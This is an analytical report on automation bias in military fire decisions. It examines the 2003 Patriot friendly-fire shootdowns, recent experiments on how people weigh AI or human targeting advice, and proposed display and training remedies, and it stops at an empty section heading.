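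Hawley reports that after the war the Army began teaching trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications. If the 2003 crew could have done the same, it had a way to check the system's label but had not learned to use it. The flight path was also on the screen, and waiting would probably have corrected the label. But waiting was risky for a crew that believed a missile was seconds away, and following the label may have seemed the safer mistake.

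Automation bias explains even less of the F/A-18 case. The officer who gave the order had not accepted the computer's report but wanted to be ready in case it was true. He made a mode error, like the sailor's in the Taiwanese missile launch, because he did not know, or did not remember, that in automatic mode "ready" meant "fire". An Army board later recommended a reprimand because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight, a judgment Hawley called hindsight.

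The definition of automation bias fits the Army better than it fits either crew. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. The Army had years to examine that evidence, far longer than the crews had to make their decisions, but it went on teaching crews to trust the system. Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and says one of the investigators told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. He is not a neutral source on this, but others have confirmed that the tests revealed the misclassification.

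### Training, data links and classification rules

Poor training would explain much of what looks like bias. The Army's board criticised "rote drills" and said the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training. Units also put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army briefing in July 2003, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), said officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. The British board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but on generic threats instead of the ones they were likely to meet.

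Training and automation bias are hard to separate here because operators learned the bias in training. An operator who has practised only on correct labels has no reason to expect a wrong one. The distinction still matters for remedies, because telling operators to be more sceptical would achieve little if they did not know which labels to doubt or how to test them.

The missing data links matter more to the Tornado shootdown than to the F/A-18 one. According to FlightGlobal, some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf, so the crew was cut off from other units. A link might have shown them that another unit was tracking a British aircraft there, providing the independent check that the earlier calculation assumed. The missing links more likely removed a chance to correct the misclassification than caused it. FlightGlobal says they caused it, but the broad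 classification criteria were enough to produce it. The Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 could talk to a headquarters, and the misunderstanding arose in that conversation.

The classification criteria and the rules for firing come closest to a direct cause of the Tornado's loss. The UK Ministry of Defence listed both as contributing factors, along with training, firing doctrine, IFF procedures and the battery's isolation. Narrower criteria might have kept the anti-radiation symbol off the screen, but they would also have let through some real missiles. The breadth of the criteria was therefore a choice about the decision threshold, made long before the war. The rules of engagement then allowed a crew to fire on the strength of the label, so the designers and commanders had already made most of the decision that appeared to be the crew's.

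US Central Command's investigation supports this reading. It found that the crew had followed its procedures and rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The US military had an interest in clearing its own crew, but if the finding is right, another crew following the same rules could well have fired too. In Hansard (2004), the British minister also declined to name a single cause.

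### Faults that soldiers met too late

*Machine Failing* traces the cause further back, to how the Army bought the software. Military software projects usually run in sequence from requirements to design, construction, testing and use. Soldiers try the system near the end, when it is too expensive to change, so their commanders have to work around any problems they find. Hawley agrees, and recalls that the Army fielded an early Patriot control panel even though it was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings.

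A similar delay had already led to deaths in 1991, when a timing error caused Patriot to miss a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The error grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists had written a correction but had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect units to run the computer for so long.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq and found that IFF had worked badly. The fault had already appeared in training exercises, and the board said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither corrected the problem nor told operators about it. According to SpaceNews, the board also thought that Patriot had too much autonomy and was hampered because it could not combine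 its data with that of other sensors.

This evidence explains the Tornado shootdown well. It is less convincing for the F/A-18 because, as *Machine Failing* concedes, false tracks from radars working close together were harder to foresee. The article also argues that even experienced operators would probably not have helped, because they had too little time and information to overrule the computers. That claim is too strong for the Tornado if the British board was right that a short delay would probably have changed the aircraft's classification.

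The rival explanations mostly describe different stages in one sequence of causes. Developers left a known fault in place, trainers did not mention it, the rules let crews act on the faulty label, and crews lacked the equipment that would have best helped them question it. Automation bias is a fair description of how operators behave at the end of that sequence, but it does not explain well what led them to behave that way. Hawley warned against blaming the crews too much, and his work is the main source for both the automation-bias account and much of the case against it.

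### Consent restored, with the old errors remaining

The Army later replaced the standby arrangement. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement and so returns them from veto control to approval control. This setting would have prevented the F/A-18 shot, because an order to get ready could no longer lead to a launch. It would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down appears to have consented to the engagement.

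The Army went further by adding people to oversee firing decisions and putting situations like those of 2003 into its training. It also rewrote the software and tried out a larger command post, because it no longer thought two people in a van could manage such decisions. Hawley watched a unit train for the test of these changes between autumn 2005 and summer 2006. The unit completed its training events without reaching the intended standard, and during the test its crews still fired on simulated friendly aircraft far too often. Because the unit had not trained properly, the test can't show how well the new software would work with well-trained crews, but it does show that operators who had every reason to know about the 2003 losses could still repeat them.

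## Experiments on AI advice and decisions to fire

Experiments can help show how a computer's advice affects decisions to fire, because researchers control what advice people get and whether it is right. A real incident, such as the Patriot crew's firing on the Tornado, can't be rerun without the computer's label. Since 2024, four research teams have published experiments of this kind on identifying or attacking an enemy.

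The experiments' results seem to conflict. In one, most people dropped their own judgement when a robot contradicted them at random. In another, labels on the screen had no measurable effect on officer cadets aiming a simulated gun. A third found signs of algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is at least as good as the alternative. Aversion can kill, as automation bias can. The crew of the USS Vincennes fired on an airliner although their computer had its correct altitude.

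### Advice about something no longer visible

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, told 135 American undergraduates that they were directing an armed drone over twelve places, some occupied by violent enemies and some by civilians. For each place, the student saw eight aerial pictures of buildings in succession, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the student had to say which mark it had carried.

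A human-like robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, then gave its own opinion. The student answered again and chose whether to fire. The robot had told the student that it was fallible and that the decision was the student's. It could not see the pictures, and it disagreed with the student in half the rounds, whatever the right answer was.

Students changed their identification in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed and kept it in 98.8% of cases when the robot agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, and accuracy fell to 53.8% after a disagreement. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference.

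If students started out equally accurate in every kind of round, these figures imply that random advice led them to abandon about 53% of their right answers. They abandoned about 72% of their wrong ones, so they kept some sense of when they had been mistaken.

The second experiment repeated the task online with 423 American adults, whose average age was 42, and three versions of the robot. People changed their identification in 67.3% of disagreements. This rate varied little between versions, and was 67.9% with the human-like robot and 65.1% with a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box. The text box is closer to what a weapon operator would see.

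Holbrook and colleagues report that accuracy in this experiment fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. If people had abandoned right and wrong answers at the same rate, accuracy would have fallen to about 45%. They say people kept right answers more often than wrong ones, which should have kept accuracy above that. One of the published figures is wrong unless people happened to start out much more accurate in the rounds where the robot disagreed. The rate at which people changed their answers does not depend on this, so it is the better number to remember.

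By the arithmetic of the previous section, people who believe an adviser is more accurate than they are should defer to it. In the second experiment, people rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so it was rational for them to defer. Their belief was false, but they had little chance to discover that, because nobody told them which answers were correct. Twelve rounds were also too few to judge the robot by how often it disagreed, although Holbrook and colleagues argue that disagreement half the time should have aroused suspicion. An adviser who was right 90% of the time would disagree with these students in about a third of rounds, and by chance would disagree in six or more of the twelve rounds in about one session in six.

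The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison. They show that unsure people readily take advice, but participants might have deferred to a confident stranger just as often.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task bears little resemblance to a real decision to fire. They showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to create uncertainty and a feeling of grave stakes. A real operator can usually look again, zoom in or wait, but some real decisions rest on a glimpse. The crew in the truck example saw a minibus before zooming in. If a computer then reported that the road was empty, the crew would have only its memory to weigh against the report.

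### Advice about something people had seen clearly

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds each. In the five easier rounds, cadets could see enough to determine the answer using a guide. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

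After the cadet answered, an adviser gave an opinion, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. One of the nine kinds of round had no advice.

The comparison group was 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. They had done the same task in 2022, in an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. In that experiment, automation bias followed a curve like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little are overconfident, rather than simply falling as people learned about AI.

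The paper contains two pairs of headline figures.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of easy rounds where the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second pair measures how often people follow the machine when it is wrong, which is what matters for a weapon. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The first pair is about half as large because the advice was correct, and so could not mislead anyone, in roughly half the rounds it counts.

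The first pair covers all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI and the person agreed from the start, although Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe it as covering only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's answer. Each of the 236 cadets did five easy rounds, and four of the nine kinds of round had AI advice, which gives about 524 easy rounds with advice. The paper reports 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, and the paper reports 1,592.

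The mix-up matters more for the paper's figures on aversion. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that both groups were far more prone to aversion than to bias. But it counts people as following advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who correctly named an aircraft as hostile, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would have counted as rejecting the AI. The paper classes 229 of the cadets' 516 rounds as aversion. If half of the 516 rounds had correct advice, that is 229 out of 258, or nearly nine in ten, and in most of those the cadet presumably already agreed with the AI.

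Accuracy in the practice rounds allows a rough correction. Cadets named 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. If they did as well in the easy rounds, their first answer was wrong in about 59 of the 258 rounds with correct advice. They switched in 29 of those, so they rejected about half of the advice that would have put them right. The public named only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, and the same calculation suggests that they rejected about four-fifths. Both estimates are loose because the practice rounds had no time limit and showed unobscured pictures. But cadets may well have been less averse than the public, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin predicted but thought they had failed to find.

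The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is a firmer result. The 95% confidence intervals for the rate of following it are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. The researchers think military training and familiarity with AI probably helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets did know more about AI, but in the statistical model neither that knowledge nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets took the survey three years later, were volunteers from one American academy, and earned a little course credit. The public's practice score was barely better than chance, so many of them may have been guessing, which would give them good reason to follow advice.

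This experiment resembles one part of air defence, identifying aircraft, although a Patriot operator works from symbols and numbers and does not see the wing tips. No one in the experiment fired anything.

### Labels on a remote gunner's screen

An Australian experiment simulated a tele-operated weapon more closely. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets play gunners who sheltered 500 metres from a checkpoint and covered a patrol with a remote weapon. The cadets watched filmed scenes of about 20 seconds on a screen, moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and they were told in the briefing that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

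Each cadet saw 12 clips from two sets. In one set, a person in military or civilian clothes, holding a rifle or a camera, came out of a cabin towards a member of the patrol. In the other, a man or woman walked past holding a gun or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of commercial object-recognition software. The labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others, and the cadets were warned in the briefing that they could be wrong.

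The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether cadets made the right decision. What the person was holding made a very large one in the first set, and the researchers' table of estimates shows how large. It codes the rifle as −1 and the camera as +1. With the sharper video, the baseline is 0.84 and the estimate for the object is −1.72. If the model is the usual logit, in which a score *s* corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*^−*s*), then:

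- for the rifle, *s* = 0.84 + 1.72 = 2.56, a 93% chance of a right decision;
- for the camera, *s* = 0.84 − 1.72 = −0.88, a 29% chance.

The right decision about a person with a camera was to hold fire, but the cadets shot that person about 71% of the time, averaged over the other conditions.

| Video | Shot the person with the rifle | Shot the person with the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Sharper | 93% | 71% |
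| Less sharp | 82% | 86% |

With the less sharp video, cadets shot people with cameras slightly more often than people with rifles, possibly because a person raising a camera looks much like a person taking aim. Their signal-detection sensitivity had fallen to about zero, and they were firing at almost everyone.

Dobos and colleagues attribute the labels' lack of effect to the cadets' confidence in what they saw. That may be right, but in these clips the confidence was badly misplaced, and a cadet who believed a correct "camera" label would have spared a harmless person. Ignoring the labels did little harm overall because, by design, they were wrong as often as right. With a reliable aid, the same habit would have lost the cadets most of the aid's benefit.

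The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. In the sharper version of the camera clips, the estimate for correct labels is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.41 to +0.41. That interval is consistent with correct labels changing the chance of sparing a person with a camera from 29% to anything between 22% and 38%. An increase to 38% would matter to an army, but an experiment with 81 people could not reliably detect it. The published table also combines rifles and cameras in one estimate for labels, so it cannot show whether a wrong "rifle" label made participants more likely to shoot a person with a camera, which is the error that most threatens civilians.

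The second set of clips had the opposite problem. Cadets decided correctly about 95% of the time, so labels could barely improve their accuracy.

This experiment has the most realistic screen and controls of the four. But the cadets knew that each clip was a test of whether to shoot, and someone held a weapon in half of the scenarios. A real gunner might watch a checkpoint for weeks without seeing a threat. The cadets also had no crewmate or commander to ask.

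### A machine's recommendation against a human's

None of the results so far shows that people treat a machine's advice differently from a person's. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the largest experiment on this question, which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a close replica of an AI targeting aid used in war. According to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers wanted to know whether people would defer more to AI because it seems objective, or would prefer human analysts because they worried about AI's limits and accountability.

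In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) summarises a study he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. The gap disappeared when participants received more detail about the basis for the recommendation. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky adds that this is a single study with clear limits, and complains that legal scholars have repeated the assumption of automation bias without testing it.

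According to a reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, each scenario in the second of the paper's two experiments came with three pieces of source data. The commenter also says that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

This is the best evidence that soldiers can be averse to algorithms, because it comes from a large sample of people with military experience and compares the same kind of decision with only the source of the advice changed. It has two weaknesses as evidence about bias, though.

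Participants' willingness to approve a strike does not show how accurately they judged it. If the AI's recommendations deserved less trust than the officers', reluctance to approve them was good judgement and, by definition, not aversion. When participants saw more detail, the gap disappeared because they became as willing to approve AI-based strikes as human-based ones, but this does not show that they became better at spotting bad strikes.

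People can also prefer human advice and still approve machine advice too easily. In a hypothetical case, an officer reviews 100 recommendations from analysts and 100 from an AI, and 20 in each group are wrong. The officer approves 90 of the analysts' recommendations and 80 of the AI's without examining any of them closely. Researchers would record this as aversion to the AI. But if the officer refused recommendations at random, about 16 of the AI's 20 wrong ones would still be approved. The comparison measures whether people defer more to a machine than to a person. Automation bias depends on whether they check the evidence, so it can exist even if they defer less to the machine.

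The West Point experiment also compared the two sources, and there the cadets hardly distinguished between them. They changed their answer 6.5% of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst, a difference well within chance. For the public the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. What moved the cadets was the description of the adviser's testing. They switched 8.5% of the time for an extensively tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing. (The paper's summary statistics put cadets' overall rate of switching at 14%, so these figures are a better guide to the differences than to the level.)

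The cadets gave more weight to the adviser described as "extensively tested", which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin interpret as sound calibration. It would be in ordinary life, but the researchers had randomised the advice, so the claim about testing was unfounded and this adviser was right no more often than the other one. An officer who receives a new weapon is in much the same position, because he or she has to rely on what the manufacturer or the army says about it.

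### Why the answers differ

The experiments counted different things, which accounts for part of the disagreement.

| Experiment | People | What they could examine | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | 135 students | A mark seen for 0.65 seconds | Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58% |
| Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | A picture seen for 7 or 10 seconds, and a guide | Changes to the AI's wrong answer | 8% of cadets' rounds, 18% of the public's |
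| Dobos and colleagues | 81 cadets | Video of the person | Right decisions with correct, wrong and no labels | No significant difference |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | The intelligence behind a proposed strike | Approvals, by source of the information | Fewer for AI |

The gap between the 58% and the 8% is partly due to their different denominators. The 58% is a share of disagreements, while the 8% is a share of all rounds with wrong advice, including those in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI. A fairer measure is how often wrong advice overturned a right answer. For Holbrook's students that was about 53%. If the people in the West Point comparison did as well as they had in practice, it was about 11% for cadets and 35% for the public. On that assumption, the public were closer to Holbrook's students than to the cadets.

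Differences in what people could see for themselves explain much of the remaining gap. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a mark, and the students who kept their answers had been more confident in them (66 out of 100) than those who changed them (49). The cadets who looked at an aircraft for several seconds, with a guide, rarely changed their answers to follow the advice. The Australian cadets had a picture in front of them and relied on it.

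The Australian result adds a complication, because the cadets shown the less sharp camera clips could not tell cameras from rifles, yet the labels had no measurable effect on them. People seem to rely on a machine when they feel unsure, and that feeling may depend little on how much the picture shows. Compressed video that still looks sharp could leave an operator unjustifiably confident. An operator who knows the picture is bad is more likely to be swayed by the label, whether or not it is correct.

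Dobos and colleagues suggest that cadets discounted the labels because they had been warned about faulty ones. The warning can't be the whole explanation, because Holbrook's robot also told people it could be wrong, and they still followed it most of the time. A warning probably works better if people have something else to rely on.

Shereshevsky's explanation is that people become reluctant to rely on machines when a decision is dangerous. The Israeli experiments support this, since the preference for human sources was strongest where the harm to civilians would be greatest. Holbrook's participants also believed the subject was serious, yet they followed the robot in most disagreements, though they were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. High stakes may therefore make people more careful about a machine's advice to kill, but not about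 its advice in general. This would give some protection to civilians if the aid is faulty, but less to soldiers who rely on it to warn them of an attack.

Participants under more time pressure were not consistently more likely to follow bad advice. The West Point cadets resisted it with only seconds to decide, while Holbrook's students had unlimited time to think after the pictures disappeared. No experiment varied time alone. At West Point, the time limit and the hidden features changed together, so their effects can't be separated. None of these experiments tested the short windows discussed earlier, in which a supervisor has ten seconds to veto a shot.

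Training may matter, but the only evidence is one comparison between cadets and the public in which several other things also differed. The Australian cadets also had military training, and nearly half had taken a course in military ethics, yet they shot most of the people holding cameras. Their training may have made them resistant to the label without making them better at recognising the object.

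The experiments also differed in when participants saw the advice. Students and West Point cadets committed to an answer before they received advice, whereas the Australian labels were on the screen from the start, as they usually are in real software. People who have already said "friendly" have an answer to defend, which they might never have formed if they had seen a red box first. The West Point cadets might therefore have followed wrong advice more often if the aircraft had been labelled from the start. The Tomahawk experiment, which showed students the ranking first, is too weak to show whether the order matters.

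### Conditions the experiments left out

In three of the four experiments, the advice was wrong about as often as it was right. No army would field such an aid, and an operator who met one in combat would soon stop using it. An aid that is right for months is more dangerous. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The Patriot crews had trained with labels that were always right. A cadet who meets ten aircraft in a 12-minute survey has no time to form the habit of trusting the aid, so the cadets' 8% is weak evidence about an operator in the sixth month of a deployment.

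Some of the reluctance in the Israeli experiments could also fade as people grew used to the aid and nothing visibly went wrong, or harden after one notorious mistake. Neither experiment tracked people over time. Reports from the war in Gaza are hard to reconcile with general scepticism. In one account, Israeli operators approved the targets of a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. A commenter on Schneier on Security wondered whether the personnel in the experiments had behaved differently because they knew that researchers were watching.

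None of the experiments measured omission errors. At West Point, people answered only once in the rounds without advice, so the researchers could not tell whether the lack of advice had reassured anyone. The Australian clips without labels had no labels on anything, so they did not test what happens when the software labels every vehicle but misses a man with a rocket launcher. Yet in the older flight simulation, the clearest evidence of automation bias came from missing alerts. An equivalent test for a gunner would be easy to film, using a scene with many correct labels and one armed person left unmarked.

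Participants in all four experiments also decided alone. A drone crew hears from analysts and commanders, who may be looking at the same label. If they have all seen "rocket launcher" on the screen, an operator who doubts the label has to contradict several people, while one who accepts it can take their agreement as confirmation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that standard procedures could also instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting mistakes would come from the organisation, so a test of individual cadets would miss them. The three researchers propose laboratory experiments with whole teams.

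## Displays and training meant to reduce automation bias

In the experiments on decisions to fire, people tended to follow a machine's advice when they felt unsure and ignore it when they felt confident, whether or not the advice was right. A remedy should reduce wrongful acceptance (following wrong advice) without increasing wrongful rejection (rejecting right advice). An operator who rejects all advice never follows wrong advice but lets real missiles through.

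Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which the operator follows the machine without looking at the evidence that contradicts it, from a strong form, in which the operator has seen that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Making the evidence easier to see should help with the weak form, but it may do little for an operator who trusts the machine's label over what they see.

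### Showing the situation or recommending an action

A status display shows what a system has detected and leaves the operator to choose a response, while a command display recommends one. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared the two in a flight simulator with simulated aircraft icing. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail require nearly opposite responses, and pilots often cannot see the tail.

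In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a display showing where ice was, and nine had a command display showing what to do. The aids were right 70% of the time. Accurate information from either display helped, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid. The harm was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

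In one set of results, pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. If those rates held throughout, an aid that was right 70% of the time would lead to stalls in about 39% of cases (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), more than with no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without one.

Sarter and Schroeder prefer status displays unless the aid is perfectly reliable, but they accept that a command may be better when a pilot has to act at once, as in a stall. That exception would also cover a ship facing a fast missile. Their experiment supports using status displays to make operators less likely to accept wrong advice, though it had only nine airline pilots in each group and no weapon operators. The designers of the redirectable Tomahawk reached a similar conclusion when they removed the ranking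 of missiles from their display.

Target labels fall between descriptions and commands. "Object about 1 m long, held at the waist" describes what the sensor found, and "rifle" interprets it. "Hostile" is close to a command, so replacing "engage" with "hostile" on a display would change very little.

### Showing how certain the software is

An operator who knows only that an aid is right 70% of the time cannot tell whether it is right in a given case. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 15 instructor pilots an overall accuracy figure for an aid and another 15 a continually updated measure of the aid's confidence. Each pilot flew 28 simulated approaches. The pilots with the updates stalled significantly less often, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't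 working. Such reversals would matter to a crew that can still divert a missile.

A confidence figure helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the software is right. Of 100 targets labelled 90% certain, about 90 should be identified correctly. Software can meet that standard in testing and fail it in use, because calibration depends on how common threats are. For example, a label calibrated on test images in which half the people are armed can be wrong if an army uses it without adjustment in a place where that proportion is different.

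| Label says | Armed, per 100 people with that label, in the test images | Where 1 person in 10 is armed | Where 1 person in 100 is armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% armed | 90 | 50 | 8 |
| 75% armed | 75 | 25 | 3 |
| 50% armed | 50 | 10 | 1 |

In the test images, a 90% label means that the evidence is nine times as likely to come from an armed person as from an unarmed one. Where one person in ten is armed, the same evidence means only a 50% chance that the person is armed. Developers can correct for this if they know the local share of armed people, but in a war they usually don't.

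Calibration is not enough by itself. Software that labelled everyone in the second place "10% armed" would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it would not distinguish armed people from unarmed ones.

Spain and Bliss (2009, *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*) had 41 students search radar images for hidden targets in a simulated military task. Each image appeared for one second, and an aid then gave its confidence that a target was there as 75%, 50% or 25%. The figures were calibrated, so it was sensible that students reported more targets as the figure rose. But with poor images, they also reported targets in 81% of the empty images labelled 75%, compared with 57% with no aid.

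Spain and Bliss compare this to automation bias, but the students did not make more false alarms overall. Only a quarter of the images labelled 75% were empty. Across the aided poor-quality images, students wrongly reported a target in about 53% of the empty ones, slightly less often than without the aid. The confidence figure shifted false alarms towards the empty images that the software had rated highly. If the images had shown people, a harmless person with a high rating would have been more likely to be reported as a target than without the aid.

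In the same experiment, when images were poor, students followed an aid described as advanced more than one described as obsolete. The West Point cadets similarly gave more weight to an "extensively tested" adviser. An operator can therefore read the same figure differently depending on the aid's reputation.

Researchers have begun to build similar displays for soldiers. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* describes a tactical map that shows how uncertain machine-made target labels are, and a simulated battle that pauses at decision points so researchers can test the users.

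### Judging before seeing the advice

If the software hides its answer until the operator has given one, the operator can use disagreements to decide which cases to re-examine. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, an operator who re-examined only the disagreements would find 72 of the better aid's 100 mistakes, while one who re-examined the same number of cases at random would find about 32.

The benefit of judging first depends on being able to re-examine the evidence. The participants in Holbrook's experiments judged first, but the picture had gone by the time the robot disagreed, and most of them changed their answers. Judging first can also make people more likely to reject correct advice, because they may defend an answer once they have given it. The West Point cadets, who also judged first, seem to have rejected about half of the advice that would have corrected them. None of the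 experiments on decisions to fire compared people who judged first with people who saw the advice first, so the case for this remedy in weapons rests mainly on reasoning.

Asking operators for their own judgement before showing them the software's also takes time and makes the aid less useful. An initial judgement of six seconds uses up most of a ten-second veto window. Boxes drawn round people in a wide scene help the operator find them, and hiding the boxes would remove that help. A compromise is to draw each box at once but leave out its label until the operator has said what is inside.

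### Source data and explanations

An operator can check an automated label only against other information, such as the original video, the radar track or the intelligence report. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) explain that when software filters out such data, experts lose the cues they used to rely on and novices never learn which cues matter.

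The Navy's prototype display, designed after the Vincennes shootdown, showed data as pictures instead of numbers. Morrison and colleagues decided that it should not filter or heavily process the data already in the ship's systems. One part involved more interpretation, using coloured squares to show how closely an aircraft matched the profile of a known threat. The officers in the tests disliked it and did not use it as intended, so the next version left it out. Alongside the evidence for and against a threat, that version listed the assumptions behind the assessment, such as that the aircraft was carrying a weapon, which a commander could check by sending a friendly aircraft to look.

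These tests are some of the most relevant evidence on any remedy in this section because they used experienced naval officers. But they measured awareness and defensive actions, so they do not show whether the display made officers less likely to accept incorrect automated advice.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite recent studies, including one by Vered and colleagues from 2023, in which explaining the software's reasons for its answer did not consistently reduce people's acceptance of wrong suggestions and sometimes increased it. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports benefits from making an aid more transparent, but feedback designed to correct people's trust did not help them use the aid more accurately.

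Both results can be true, because some explanations are easier for the operator to check than others. The explanation "Rifle, because the object is long, straight and metallic" sounds reasonable but also describes a shovel. If the display outlines the part of the image that led to the label, the operator can see a shovel blade.

Experimenters also have to count more than agreement. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

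| | Right ones approved (of 80) | Wrong ones approved (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 8 | 72 |
| With explanations | 76 | 16 | 80 |

Explanations raise accuracy from 72% to 80% here, but they also double the number of wrong approvals. An experimenter who reported only accuracy would miss that increase. If each wrong approval is a strike on a harmless person, the army may prefer operators without explanations. The Israeli experiments in *Black Box Warfare* raise the same problem because they measured approvals, not accuracy.

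Military research does not always distinguish trust from good judgement. According to *Trusted Partners*, published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, defence researchers have studied trust in human-machine teams less than ways to build trust into systems through features such as explainability. More trust helps only if the operator previously trusted the system too little.

### Counter-arguments and deliberate friction

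Jovchevski and colleagues recommend adding friction, features that make it harder to accept advice without thinking. One kind, which they call a defeater, is a warning in the display that gives a reason to doubt the software. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data behind the advice, and a rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different answer. In the truck example, a warning that the object is only six pixels long would undercut the label "rocket", and a note about a half-dug trench in the next field would rebut it.

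A defeater helps only if it appears more often when the software is wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and defeaters appear on 8 of those and on 12 of the 90 right ones. An operator who examines the 20 recommendations with defeaters finds eight mistakes. If only one recommendation in 100 is wrong and the defeaters are equally accurate, about 14 appear and, on average, fewer than one marks a mistake. Operators would soon learn to ignore them, as people do with repeated confirmation prompts. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge this risk and add that too many defeaters could leave the operator to make the whole judgement again.

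Their other proposal, the reflection machine, gives the operator questions instead of evidence. It might ask why the software made its recommendation, what else could explain the picture and what the operator may have overlooked. They argue that people are less likely to defer to such a system because it does not present its output as fact. This argument is only partly convincing, because questions can also lead people. "Have you ruled out a weapon under the blanket?" pushes an operator towards firing, and "Could these be farmers?" pushes them away from it. Whoever writes the questions therefore helps set the decision threshold.

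Jovchevski and colleagues accept that the proposal takes too long for decisions made in seconds, and suggest using it at earlier stages, such as mission planning. A crew that watches a car for eight hours, as in Kabul, would have time for several questions. The researchers also warn that operators may answer by rote, and suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that depend on the previous answer.

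They argue for both tools on philosophical grounds and report no experiment of their own. Developers are exploring reflection machines mainly in medicine and public safety. A weapon crew using them would probably accept fewer wrong targets but reject more correct ones, since any pause gives a correct target time to move away. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the target, as it does with approval and veto control.

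### Training with an aid that fails on purpose

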